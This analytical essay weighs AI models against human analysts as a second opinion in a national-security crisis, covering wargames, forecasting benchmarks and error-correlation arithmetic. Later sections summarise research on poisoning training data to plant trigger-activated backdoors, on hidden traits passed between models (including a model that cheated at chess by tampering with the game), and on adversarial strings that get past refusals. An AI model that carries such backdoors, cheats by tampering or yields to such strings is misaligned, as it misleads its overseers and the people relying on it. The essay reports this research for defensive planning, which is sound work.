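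Spiro also tested whether the models had influenced the crowd. For 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first forecast from February 2023 on. The crowd had moved towards the models' answers, but it had also moved towards the truth, and after allowing for that, Spiro detected no separate influence from the models. The best estimate was that the crowd moved half a point towards the models for every 20 points between them, with a margin of error from half a point away to a point and a half towards. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the best estimate.

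That second reading came a few months after the launch, before the models whose answers Spiro used existed. Metaculus regulars were also far more accurate than those models and had little reason to copy them. So the study gives a ministry little evidence about analysts who have used chatbots for years. An analyst who works without a chatbot this week may have learned about the neighbour's army from one last spring, and the definition of a human-only channel allows this.

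### Experts and models in the same crisis

Wargames are much closer to the border crisis than photographs or survey experiments are. But they mostly record what players choose to do, which depends on how much risk they will accept as well as on what they believe. Two teams could both put the chance of attack at 40%, and one might mobilise while the other waits, but nobody could mark either choice as an error. A wargame can therefore show that people and models behave differently without showing that they would be wrong about different things.

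*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison. In its war game, 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, advised an American president as Chinese militia boats crowded a US carrier group near Taiwan. In the second of two moves, a new AI-enabled weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The designers wrote the game so that none of the options, including doing nothing, was best. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams of players in the same game.

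GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine. All three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did. But among teams that had shown restraint in the first move, 65% of the human teams turned aggressive in the second, compared with 73% for GPT-4 and 86% for GPT-4o. The human figure has a margin of error of about 14 points, so only the gap with GPT-4o is at all persuasive.

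The simulated discussions are more relevant to the border panel than the choices. The imaginary players rarely disagreed, even when instructed to, which the researchers describe as "farcical harmony". Making every player a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath had no detectable effect on what the team did. A ministry that asked one of these models to play six analysts with different backgrounds would have received the same opinion from all six. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers expected later ones to argue better.

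A smaller game suggests how much an adversary's response can depend on whether it faces people or a model. In December 2023 George Mason University adapted the Taiwan scenario for two American teams, one of people and one run by GPT-4, which each faced the same human team playing China. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) reports that the human American team threatened force, launched cyber operations and escorted ships through a Chinese blockade, while GPT-4 mostly sought talks and tried to limit the confrontation. The China team backed down against the human team but attacked the Taiwanese islands of Kinmen and Matsu when it played GPT-4.

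This is weak evidence that GPT-4 got the crisis wrong, because it comes from a single game in which Americans played China and overheard some of the human team's discussions. Another China team might have responded to the same threats with an attack. GPT-4 also suggested measures the people had missed, such as plans for evacuation and for countering propaganda, and the human players said afterwards that they would probably have considered them. These suggestions are a more promising sign of a useful second channel than the difference in aggression, since noticing an overlooked option doesn't depend on how the opponent reacts.

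In a later George Mason game, a model had to imitate an adversary, which is closer to what the border panel does. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes how ChatGPT played Russia in an Arctic crisis against 15 NATO defence attachés and other military representatives. Outside specialists on Russia found its mix of legal claims, deniable sabotage and economic pressure realistic, but they also found ChatGPT more logical and measured than the Kremlin. It never made a direct nuclear threat or acted disproportionately.

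If a model predicts that the neighbour will plan carefully, it will underrate the risk of a reckless attack. Wolfe attributes the caution partly to the instructions, which penalised escalation and did not describe Putin's temperament, and partly to training on text that favours tidy reasoning. The specialists' verdict is also only an opinion about how Russia would have acted. Still, it is one of the few comparisons in this literature between a model's picture of an adversary and experience of a real one.

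### How models differ from one another in a crisis

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put 151 scenarios to eight models, varying the country the model was advising and some of the wording. They asked each version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that involved threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Of the 28 pairs of models, 27 differed by more than chance would explain. Nuclear use alone stayed below 2% for every model.

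Different rates don't necessarily mean different judgement, so this is weaker support for a multi-model panel than it first appears. Suppose ERNIE recommends a nuclear threat in the eight most alarming of 100 scenarios, and GLM recommends one in those eight and the next 15. They disagree 15 times, yet they rank the dangers identically and could both have missed the same one. The study can't show whether the models make the same mistakes, because its scenarios have no right answers and no human experts have answered them for comparison.

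Much of the disagreement is also noise. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Gemini was the steadiest at 72%, and DeepSeek the least steady at 25%. On about a quarter of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If two models on the border panel disagree, staff should ask each of them several more times before telling the leaders the panel is split.

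Models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%). Some of this difference may be justified, since states have different doctrines. But a panel's answers would reflect such expectations about any neighbour it could identify by name, and so would the analysts'. Staff can at least test the panel by changing the country's name in the file and running it again.

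Even a single model may behave differently when it faces a deadline. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises, and none of them ever made a concession or withdrew. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without a deadline. In the three with a deadline, GPT-5.2 went from passive to willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack, and won them all. Six games between two models are too few to establish a pattern, but a ministry that had tested GPT-5.2 only on slow crises might not have expected it to escalate so far in a two-day one.

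Changing a model's settings or the wording of its prompt can affect its behaviour as much as switching models might. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Elbaum and Panter ran a wargame with Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, playing every country. Making its answers less random cut the escalation score by 48%, and a short instruction to think about de-escalation cut it by 57%. They present this as reassuring because users can easily make both changes. But if an official adds the same calming instruction to every prompt in a panel of models, it will move all of them in one direction, and their agreement will partly reflect that instruction. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent tested nine models on an invented nuclear standoff, and some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

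In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) suggest why models escalate so readily. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and far fewer writers have asked how to accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. They keep their doubts for private meetings, which are missing from models' training data. If this is right, the former attaché has an advantage, because he or she may have sat in such meetings. The younger analysts may have less of an advantage, because they learned the subject from the same classic books.

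Panda and Reddie also object that games between models provide evidence about models but very little about people. The objection is fair, but one part of Payne's design could help address it. Before each move, every model had to predict its opponent's next move and state how confident it was. Unlike the choice of a move, that prediction has a right answer, which is known at the end of the turn.

Payne's study did not collect the same predictions from people, but an intelligence agency could. The CIA and In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with it, already run games in which people play alongside or against simulated characters (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, 2025). If the six analysts and the panel each wrote down a probability for the opposing team's next move, 20 games of 15 turns would give 300 scored predictions by people and models on the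 same questions. The opposing team would have to be people, preferably ones who know the neighbour well, because playing against a simulated team would measure only how well each channel predicts a chatbot.

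## How accurate a second opinion must be to help

Such games would also show whether the analysts or the models are more accurate, which the leaders need to know as well as how similar the errors are. Even if the six analysts are less accurate than a second model, they could still be the better check on the main team's model, because a second model that repeats the first one's mistakes can't correct them. It is possible to calculate how much less accurate the analysts can be and still be the better check.

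### The break-even point

Suppose the leaders want to know how many troops are at the border, and an official averages two estimates. Call the errors e₁ and e₂, their typical sizes (standard deviations) s₁ and s₂, and their correlation *r*. Assume that neither channel is biased. The average is wrong by (e₁ + e₂) / 2, and squaring that gives a quarter of e₁² + e₂² + 2e₁e₂. Over many estimates, e₁² averages s₁², e₂² averages s₂², and e₁e₂ averages r × s₁ × s₂. So:

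error variance of the average = (s₁² + s₂² + 2 × r × s₁ × s₂) / 4

Suppose the main team's model typically misses by 10,000 troops. A second model is just as accurate, and its errors correlate with the first's at 0.77, the average that Spiro measured on forecasting questions. With errors measured in units of 10,000 troops, the average of the two estimates has a variance of (1 + 1 + 1.54) / 4 = 0.885, so the typical error falls only to about 9,400. If the second estimate came instead from equally accurate analysts whose errors correlate with the model's at 0.3, the typical error would fall to about 8,100. The analysts could typically miss by up to 13,200, or 1.3 times as much as the model, and still help at least as much as the second model.

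An official who knows that the analysts are less accurate can give them less weight. The lowest variance comes from this weight on the second channel:

best weight = (s₁² − r × s₁ × s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2 × r × s₁ × s₂)

With the best weights, the analysts' typical error can be as much as 1.55 times the model's. At that point, their estimate gets 22% of the weight in the combined answer.

| Correlation between analysts and main model | Break-even error, equal weights | Break-even error, best weights |
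|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.59 times the model's | 2.77 times |
| 0.3 | 1.32 times | 1.55 times |
| 0.6 | 1.10 times | 1.13 times |
| 0.77 | the same as the model's | the same |

The 0.3 is an assumption. Studies of people and models have found 0.22 on social-science experiments and about 0.4 on distorted photographs, but neither task is much like crisis analysis. If the figure were 0.6, the analysts would have to be nearly as accurate as the second model.

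For forecasts of events, 0.6 may be a fairer guess for the correlation between the analysts' errors and the model's. Spiro's 0.77 correlation between models includes luck, which could make up about half of the models' error variance. Equally accurate analysts could therefore show a correlation of about 0.5 with the model on the same measure, even if their misjudgements were unrelated to the model's. Removing luck from both correlations doesn't support the generous figure either. If the models' misjudgements correlate at 0.5 and the analysts' correlate with the model's at 0.3, the analysts' misjudgements can be only about 1.15 times as large as the model's for the analysts to help as much as a second model with equal weights, or 1.18 times with the best weights.

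Finding the best weights also requires a long record of scored answers, which the six analysts won't have. Equal weights need no record, but the resulting average can be less accurate than the model alone. If the analysts' errors and the model's have a correlation of 0.3, this happens when the analysts' typical error is more than 1.46 times the model's. At a correlation of 0.6, the limit is 1.23 times.

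The formula accounts only for random error. If both models put the chance of attack ten points too high and the analysts don't share that bias, averaging one model with the analysts halves it, which would justify using analysts whose estimates have more random error. But Spiro's human crowd shared the models' bias on geopolitical questions.

### When a mixed pair wins

Steyvers and colleagues worked out when a person paired with an image-recognition program is more accurate than either two people or two programs, then checked the theory in 320 comparisons on their distorted photographs. The mixed pair did better than both only in a "relatively narrow band" where the person and the program were about equally accurate. Pairing a person with AlexNet, a weak program, was sometimes less accurate than pairing two people.

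Their theoretical band assumes correlations of 0.33 for a mixed pair, 0.62 for two people and 0.71 for two programs. With those figures and the best-weights arithmetic above, the mixed pair is the best choice until the person is about 1.4 times as noisy as the program, or the program about 1.3 times as noisy as the person. Cutting the mixed pair's correlation to zero widened the band, but the mixed pair was still not the best choice when the gap in ability was large enough.

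Inside the band, the less accurate candidate can be the better second opinion. A program that was less accurate than a person could still improve that person's answers more than a second person did. Likewise, a person could improve a program's answers more than a second program did, even when the second program was more accurate than the person.

These pairs benefited from weights that the researchers fitted on images with known labels, and from the use of each member's confidence. On the most distorted photographs, mixed pairs were right 74.8% of the time when the method accounted for each member's confidence and habitual mistakes with particular labels, and 63.6% when it accounted for neither. Six analysts who report only "exercise" or "attack" would lose much of that benefit, so they should give a probability.

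### Ten professionals against ten bots

Models have almost caught up with the best human forecasters, which matters if people must be nearly as accurate as models for their second opinion to help. Metaculus runs tournaments in which professional forecasters compete with bots, programs that use language models to research and answer questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

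For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for the actual outcome divided by the professionals' probability for it. If the professionals gave that outcome 70%, a 20-point deficit means the bots gave it 57%, and a 0.26-point deficit means the bots gave it 69.8%.

The summer difference was not significant (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so either team could have been somewhat better than the other. Professionals still took the top four individual places and six of the top ten.

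A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, equivalent to giving 62% where the professionals gave 70%. The full team did much worse than the top ten bots because most of the added bots were weaker. A ministry therefore has to select its panel on past scores. Wilson's analysis of the spring season, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), describes a sound method. Metaculus picked the ten bots on one set of questions and compared them with the professionals on another, so luck in the selection could not inflate the result.

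Most of the top bots' errors could have a common source, even though separate teams built the bots. In the spring survey of bot makers, the ten highest-placed respondents outside Metaculus all used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model in their final forecasts. The software around the model also matters. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, good software is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying model, so a ministry that simply types its question into a chatbot shouldn't expect to match the top bots' results.

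The professionals, too, differ somewhat from the six analysts. In spring they had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. They may also have used AI. De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that top human forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their own analysis. Analysts who gave it up might be less accurate than those forecasters.

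An AI also won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says the Cup is closer to an exhibition than a strict head-to-head test.

### ForecastBench and its human baseline

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models. The institute said the results fit parity better than they fit AI being ahead.

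*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) explains that a perfect oracle scores 100 on the scale and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 50. In October, the typical superforecaster scored 68.9, the best AI system 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and language models without special tuning just over 61.

A forecaster's typical error in percentage points is 100 minus their score, so these scores can be compared with the break-even table. Superforecasters and the best AI both have a typical error of about 31 points. An analyst that accurate is a better partner than an equally accurate second model, provided the analyst's errors are less like the main model's. Ordinary people's typical error is 37.2 points, 1.19 times the best AI's. That is accurate enough if their errors have a correlation of 0.3 with the model's, but not if the correlation is 0.6.

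The six analysts may be closer in accuracy to the ordinary people than to the superforecasters. Harford recalls that in Tetlock's 2005 book, subject specialists barely outperformed "dart-throwing chimps". A ministry that wants its analysts' forecasts to improve an average should therefore choose some analysts for their scores on past forecasting questions, even if they know less about the neighbour than the former attaché does.

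Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the claim of parity. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the human scores date from July 2024 and come from individuals who worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, though research has found that teams of forecasters beat individuals. It also says that many questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are unlike those decision makers bring to it.

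The company has a commercial interest, but its main objection is sound. The institute itself warns that its comparison across different questions "grows less reliable over time". *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that the superforecasters' published score on questions from prediction platforms fell by 4.7 points in four months because the scale had shifted. The score was still based on the same forecasts, which 39 people had made on a single day.

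Metaculus's tournaments avoid much of this problem because the professionals and bots answered the same new questions. In July, Good Judgment could still cite Metaculus's statement that professionals led every season "by a large margin". The spring and summer results have made that statement out of date, and they are better evidence of near-parity than ForecastBench is.

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Harford wrote in mid-October that the institute was still gathering human forecasts. On 19 November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July announcement as evidence that AI had caught up.

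### Forecasts borrowed from people

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms. Entrants to the main leaderboard can see the crowd's probability as it stood ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus calculated that anyone who simply copied that probability would have scored 70.93 on these questions in August, when superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. Of 527 entries, 442 did demonstrably worse than copying the crowd. None did demonstrably better after Dominus allowed for the chance that some of the 527 tests would show an advantage by luck, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters would each have done demonstrably better if tested alone.

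ForecastBench also ran its own models on the same questions with and without the market price. They scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%, so most of their apparent skill came from human traders. These models lacked the research tools that leading entrants use, so the best systems may not depend as heavily on prices.

Some entrants may be copying market prices. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. Dominus lists six high-ranking anonymous entries in which between 41% and 67% of forecasts fell within half a percentage point of the market price. Dominus cautions that this resemblance doesn't prove copying, and the teams behind these entries don't publish what their prompts contained. The superforecasters had the same prices, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

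Relying on a good price helps a forecaster be accurate, but it makes a second opinion less independent. Suppose a model and a team of analysts start from the same price and make unrelated adjustments. If the variance of the price's error is four times the variance of each one's adjustments, the errors in their final forecasts will have a correlation of 0.8. At that level, the analysts would be worth choosing over a second model only if they were slightly more accurate than it.

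Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test that shows the same reliance. An AI system forecast the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did, but according to its own explanation of one forecast, it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says Superforecasters did better. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market's estimate stayed in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but a forecast of 100% scores only slightly better than one of 92% when the event happens, and much worse when it doesn't.

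The ministry should therefore test its models without market prices or other people's forecasts, which may be missing in a crisis where the key evidence is secret. If a model's score falls sharply, most of its earlier accuracy came from those prices and forecasts.

### From public questions to a secret crisis

Even models that forecast well without borrowing have mostly done so on questions that public records settle within months. The border crisis differs from those questions in several ways, not all of them bad for models. De Neufville thinks models' biggest advantage is how much research they can do, since a model can do in half an hour what would take a person a week. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. The same ability would be useful for reading a file of several thousand images and intercepts in two days.

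The models' advantage should shrink where there are few precedents. De Neufville credits much of their success to careful use of base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened before. He thinks the models' judgement is generally worse than people's because they lack the feel for events that comes from living through them. If the neighbour has massed troops only twice in 30 years, the base rate is a weak guide, and the former attaché's experience may be more useful.

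People and AI can make the same mistake when precedents are misleading. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) within the year, and AI solved one in September. A neighbouring country that has always backed down could likewise surprise both human analysts and AI models by standing firm.

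Deception is a harder obstacle. Metaculus tournaments test bots on questions such as Tesla's delivery figures, which nobody falsifies to fool them. If the message about the trains was planted, the accuracy and error correlation that a ministry measured on genuine evidence may both be wrong. Public tournaments can't show whether the analysts would be more likely than the models to doubt the message.

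Leaders also ask conditional questions, such as whether the neighbour will attack if they mobilise. Alexander reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such questions and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought AI had since improved but still trailed top superforecasters.

Even a correct conditional forecast may not tell leaders what to do. Governments mobilise mainly when an attack already looks likely, so attacks could follow mobilisation more often than they follow inaction, even if mobilising deters them. To isolate the effect of mobilising, a forecaster has to compare situations that are alike except for the mobilisation. The institute is studying this with Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

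A leaderboard can also reward overconfidence. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a system that picks one outcome of an uncertain event, such as an election, and answers every related question as though that outcome were certain. Half the time it scores badly, but the other half it may beat every cautious forecaster. Among hundreds of entrants, the winner may be a system that took this gamble and got lucky. A ministry that relied on it in a crisis would get forecasts that understate the uncertainty.

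### If models pull well ahead

Alexander estimated that general-purpose models were about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems in November, and he expected them to match top humans by the end of 2026. If models keep improving, the analysts' error relative to the models' will eventually pass the break-even point. Suppose the analysts and models start out equally accurate, and then the models' typical error halves while the analysts' stays the same. At a correlation of 0.3, giving both channels equal weight would make the typical error 24% larger than the main model's alone. The best weights would give the analysts about 10% of the weight and reduce the error by 2%, compared with 6% for a second model. At a correlation of 0.6, no positive weight on the analysts would help.

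Models might also become more alike as they improve, which would make human analysts more useful by comparison. Suppose the errors of two leading models correlated at 0.9, and the analysts' errors correlated with a model's at 0.3. The analysts would then be as useful as a second model if their error were 1.4 times the model's with equal weights, or 1.9 times with the best weights. At twice the model's error, they would still be less useful than a second model, though only slightly with the best weights.

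*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* concludes that if the AI is simply more accurate, a person could just follow it, which raises the question of why a human should be involved at all, except for legal and ethical reasons. One answer is Harford's point that forecasting is valuable partly because it makes experts and decision makers think a problem through. Leaders who had worked through several possible attacks might react better to one that no channel predicted.

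The leaders can also treat the analysts' disagreement as a reason to investigate, instead of averaging the two opinions. Suppose the main model is wrong in 5% of crises, and the analysts disagree with it in 60% of those cases and in 20% of the cases where it is right. When they disagree, the chance that the model is wrong rises from 5% to about 14%. The leaders should still believe the model, but they might spend a few hours checking whether the trains exist. Over 100 crises, the analysts would object 22 times and be right three times. They would be useful only to leaders who kept taking their objections seriously despite the 19 false alarms.

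## Which arrangement is harder to compromise

An adversary could cause some of those false alarms on purpose. If leaders stop to investigate whenever the analysts and the model disagree, a neighbour can delay them by a day just by causing a disagreement. Forecasting records can't measure this risk, so the evidence comes from experiments in tampering with models and from the history of espionage.

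### Deceiving leaders and delaying them

If the neighbour wants the leaders to believe something false, such as that its troops are only on a training exercise, it must sway every channel or the one channel the leaders trust. To cause only delay and confusion, it just has to make one channel disagree with the others.

If each channel independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, the adversary's chance of controlling everything the leaders hear is 5% with one channel, 0.25% with two and about 0.01% with three. Extra channels therefore make the leaders harder to deceive. But the adversary's chance of controlling at least one channel, which could let it confuse them, rises from 5% with one channel to 9.75% with two and 14.3% with three.

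How much this matters depends on how the leaders use the answers. If they follow the main team whatever anyone else reports, the adversary still has a 5% chance of success because it only needs to deceive that team. If they refuse to mobilise until all the channels agree, one compromised channel can stop them. Under majority rule, the adversary needs to compromise two of the three channels, which it has a 0.7% chance of doing. If the channels report probabilities, taking the median gives similar protection.

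In the border crisis, the neighbour may only need to cause delay. If the leaders spend their two days arguing over one assessment that differs from the others, the neighbour gains almost as much as if it had convinced everyone. Delay is also harder to recognise as an attack, because uncompromised channels disagree too.

### When one cause reaches both channels

The 0.25% figure assumes that no single cause can compromise both channels. Suppose instead that a fifth of each channel's 5% risk comes from a common cause, such as a forged document that misleads both. That cause compromises both channels 1% of the time. Separate attacks, each with about a 4% chance of success, both succeed another 0.16% of the time. The total is about 1.2%, nearly five times the figure for independent channels.

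| Channels | All compromised, no common cause | All compromised, with common cause | Some but not all compromised, with common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.2% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 11.5% |

These figures are invented, but whenever separate attacks are rare, the common cause accounts for most of the risk that both channels are compromised. In this example, halving the risk of a separate attack on each channel would lower the joint risk only from 1.16% to 1.04%, while halving the risk from the common cause would lower it to 0.66%. A third channel exposed to the same common cause barely helps against deception, and it gives the adversary another way to start a dispute.

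### False material on the web

Developers collect much of their training text from the same public web pages, so a government that fills the web with a claim may reach several model families at once, even if it isn't targeting models. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran six linked studies, which began with state-coordinated media in open training data and went on to audits of commercial models. They found that models' answers were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom.

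A smaller test supports the same conclusion. Euronews (2026) reported that the organisation Policy Genome asked six chatbots seven questions about Russian propaganda claims: Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, China's DeepSeek and Russia's Alice. The language of the question affected how likely the answers were to contain disinformation.

Some campaigns may target chatbots directly. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a network of pro-Kremlin websites in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. That doesn't prove that the network's content was in any chatbot's training data, since chatbots can also find it by searching the web. On subjects that reliable outlets ignore, a search may find little else. A remote stretch of border could easily be such a subject.

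The six analysts have some protection, because the specialist in the neighbour's politics knows which newspapers the state runs. But foreign reporters may repeat an official claim, and the analysts read those reporters too.

### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means placing documents in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. The change may be a *backdoor*, which takes effect only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. A model with a backdoor could pass all of a ministry's tests and still give a wrong analysis of a particular crisis.

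Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They found that 250 poisoned documents, but not 100, were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish when they met a trigger phrase. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data.

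Planted text also has to survive the filters that developers use to clean their data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated planting text in public comments on web pages to estimate how much would get through. About 0.13% of the documents in a typical web collection could end up carrying planted text, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of a recent training set. That is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, since it assumes that the adversary reaches every page where the researchers detected comments.

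Changing a model's opinions is harder than making it produce gibberish. Graf and colleagues trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and the models came to favour it too. Ordinary later training then removed much of the bias, especially from larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and one eleven times larger kept under 15%. But *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites earlier studies in which other planted behaviours survived two common kinds of later training.

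None of these experiments tested a current leading model or a military judgement. Analysts would recognise gibberish, but it could still delay them if a model produced it whenever a file mentioned a certain town. It is also uncertain whether the same poisoning would affect several model families. Rival developers may well collect the same planted page, but Souly and Graf and their colleagues did not test whether one set of documents would pass two companies' filters.

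### Traits that pass from one model to another

A model trained on another model's outputs may pick up more than that model's visible mistakes. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, "teacher" models with a trait, such as a fondness for owls, wrote only sequences of numbers, and "student" models trained on those numbers acquired the trait. Nature Asia gives the example of a GPT-4.1 teacher and a GPT-4.1 student, and notes that the traits tested were simple.

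More complicated traits can also pass from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student that trained only on the teacher's number sequences then answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's. In another test, the teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model without the extra training.

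In these experiments, teacher and student came from the same base model. Results conflict on whether traits cross from one base model to another, which is the important question for a panel of rival model families.

| Study | Test between families | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) | Number sequences, Qwen and OLMo | No transfer in either direction |
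| Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* | Number sequences, Pythia and OLMo | Weak transfer in 14% of runs |
| Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer* | Short written answers, several families | Strong transfer in most cases |

Tang and colleagues counted a transfer when a student favoured the teacher's chosen animal more than every comparison model did. That happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student were the same model, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When they came from different model families, the median gain in the successful runs was 2.5 points.

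Ordinary prose seems to carry a bias much better than numbers do. Draganov and colleagues told Google's Gemma 3 to favour Ronald Reagan while it wrote brief answers to everyday requests, then removed every answer that seemed to refer to Reagan. They trained GPT-4.1 on the remaining answers, and it named Reagan 80% of the time when asked about its favourite. The figure was 96% for a Qwen model and 74% for a Llama model, but only 6% for Gemma 4. None of eleven ways of cleaning the data reliably stopped the transfer. When another model reworded every training answer, GPT-4.1 still named Reagan 60% of the time.

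The attack needs favourable conditions. In the main tests, all the training examples came from the biased model, and the effect depended on the share that did. A developer that distils a rival's model comes close to those conditions. If the rival's model had a hidden tendency to treat the neighbour as peaceful, two families on the border panel might share it, and nobody reading the training data would see why.

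Researchers also disagree about how robust the number-sequence effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect disappeared when they retrained all of a model's weights instead of training a small add-on, which takes less compute. Tang and colleagues later produced the effect with full retraining, though in a very small model.

### Inputs, hosts and contractors

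An adversary can also tamper with what models read during a crisis. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of text that made open models answer requests they were supposed to refuse. The same strings worked on Google's PaLM 2 up to 66% of the time, but on Claude 2 about 2% of the time. These models are long out of date, and getting past a refusal is different from distorting an analysis. Still, one input can affect some model families and not others, which favours a mixed panel. A person would see only nonsense text. But a well-forged message about trains could mislead both people and models without any technical trick.

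Several models can also fail together if they reach their users through the same company. On 18 November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude for hours. A classified network probably wouldn't depend on Cloudflare, but it has intermediaries of its own. In the essay on ensemble governance, prue points to contractors such as Palantir, which build models into systems at many agencies, and argues that governments need variety among these firms as well as among developers.

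If one contractor's software sends the border file to all three models and displays their answers, an intruder in that software could alter the file or the answers for all three. The intruder could not use it to influence six analysts reading a printed file, unless the same software produced the printout.

### The order of June 2026

Leaders can also lose access to a channel without anyone tampering with it. This is less dangerous than compromise in one way, because staff notice at once and nobody receives a false answer. But it can leave leaders without a second opinion when they most need one.

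At 5:21pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government letter ordering it to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but disputed that this justified a recall. It could not check users' nationality in real time, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters, so it turned both models off for everyone and kept its other models available.

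The government exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restrictions on 26 June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and hadn't needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

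A ministry that relied on Fable 5 would have lost it for 19 days, far longer than the border crisis lasts. It could have fallen back on an older Claude model, but its test results for Fable 5 would not have applied to that model. A ministry that also had GPT and Gemini would have lost one of its three channels. This is a good reason to buy from several developers even if their models make nearly the same mistakes.

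Using models from several developers doesn't remove the risk, though. DW reported that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners that June, also at the government's request. This held back a new model instead of withdrawing one in use, but it meant that one government had restricted two of the main American developers in the same month. The law firm Mayer Brown called it unprecedented to treat remote access to a model as an export, and warned that the same reasoning could extend to other developers' models.

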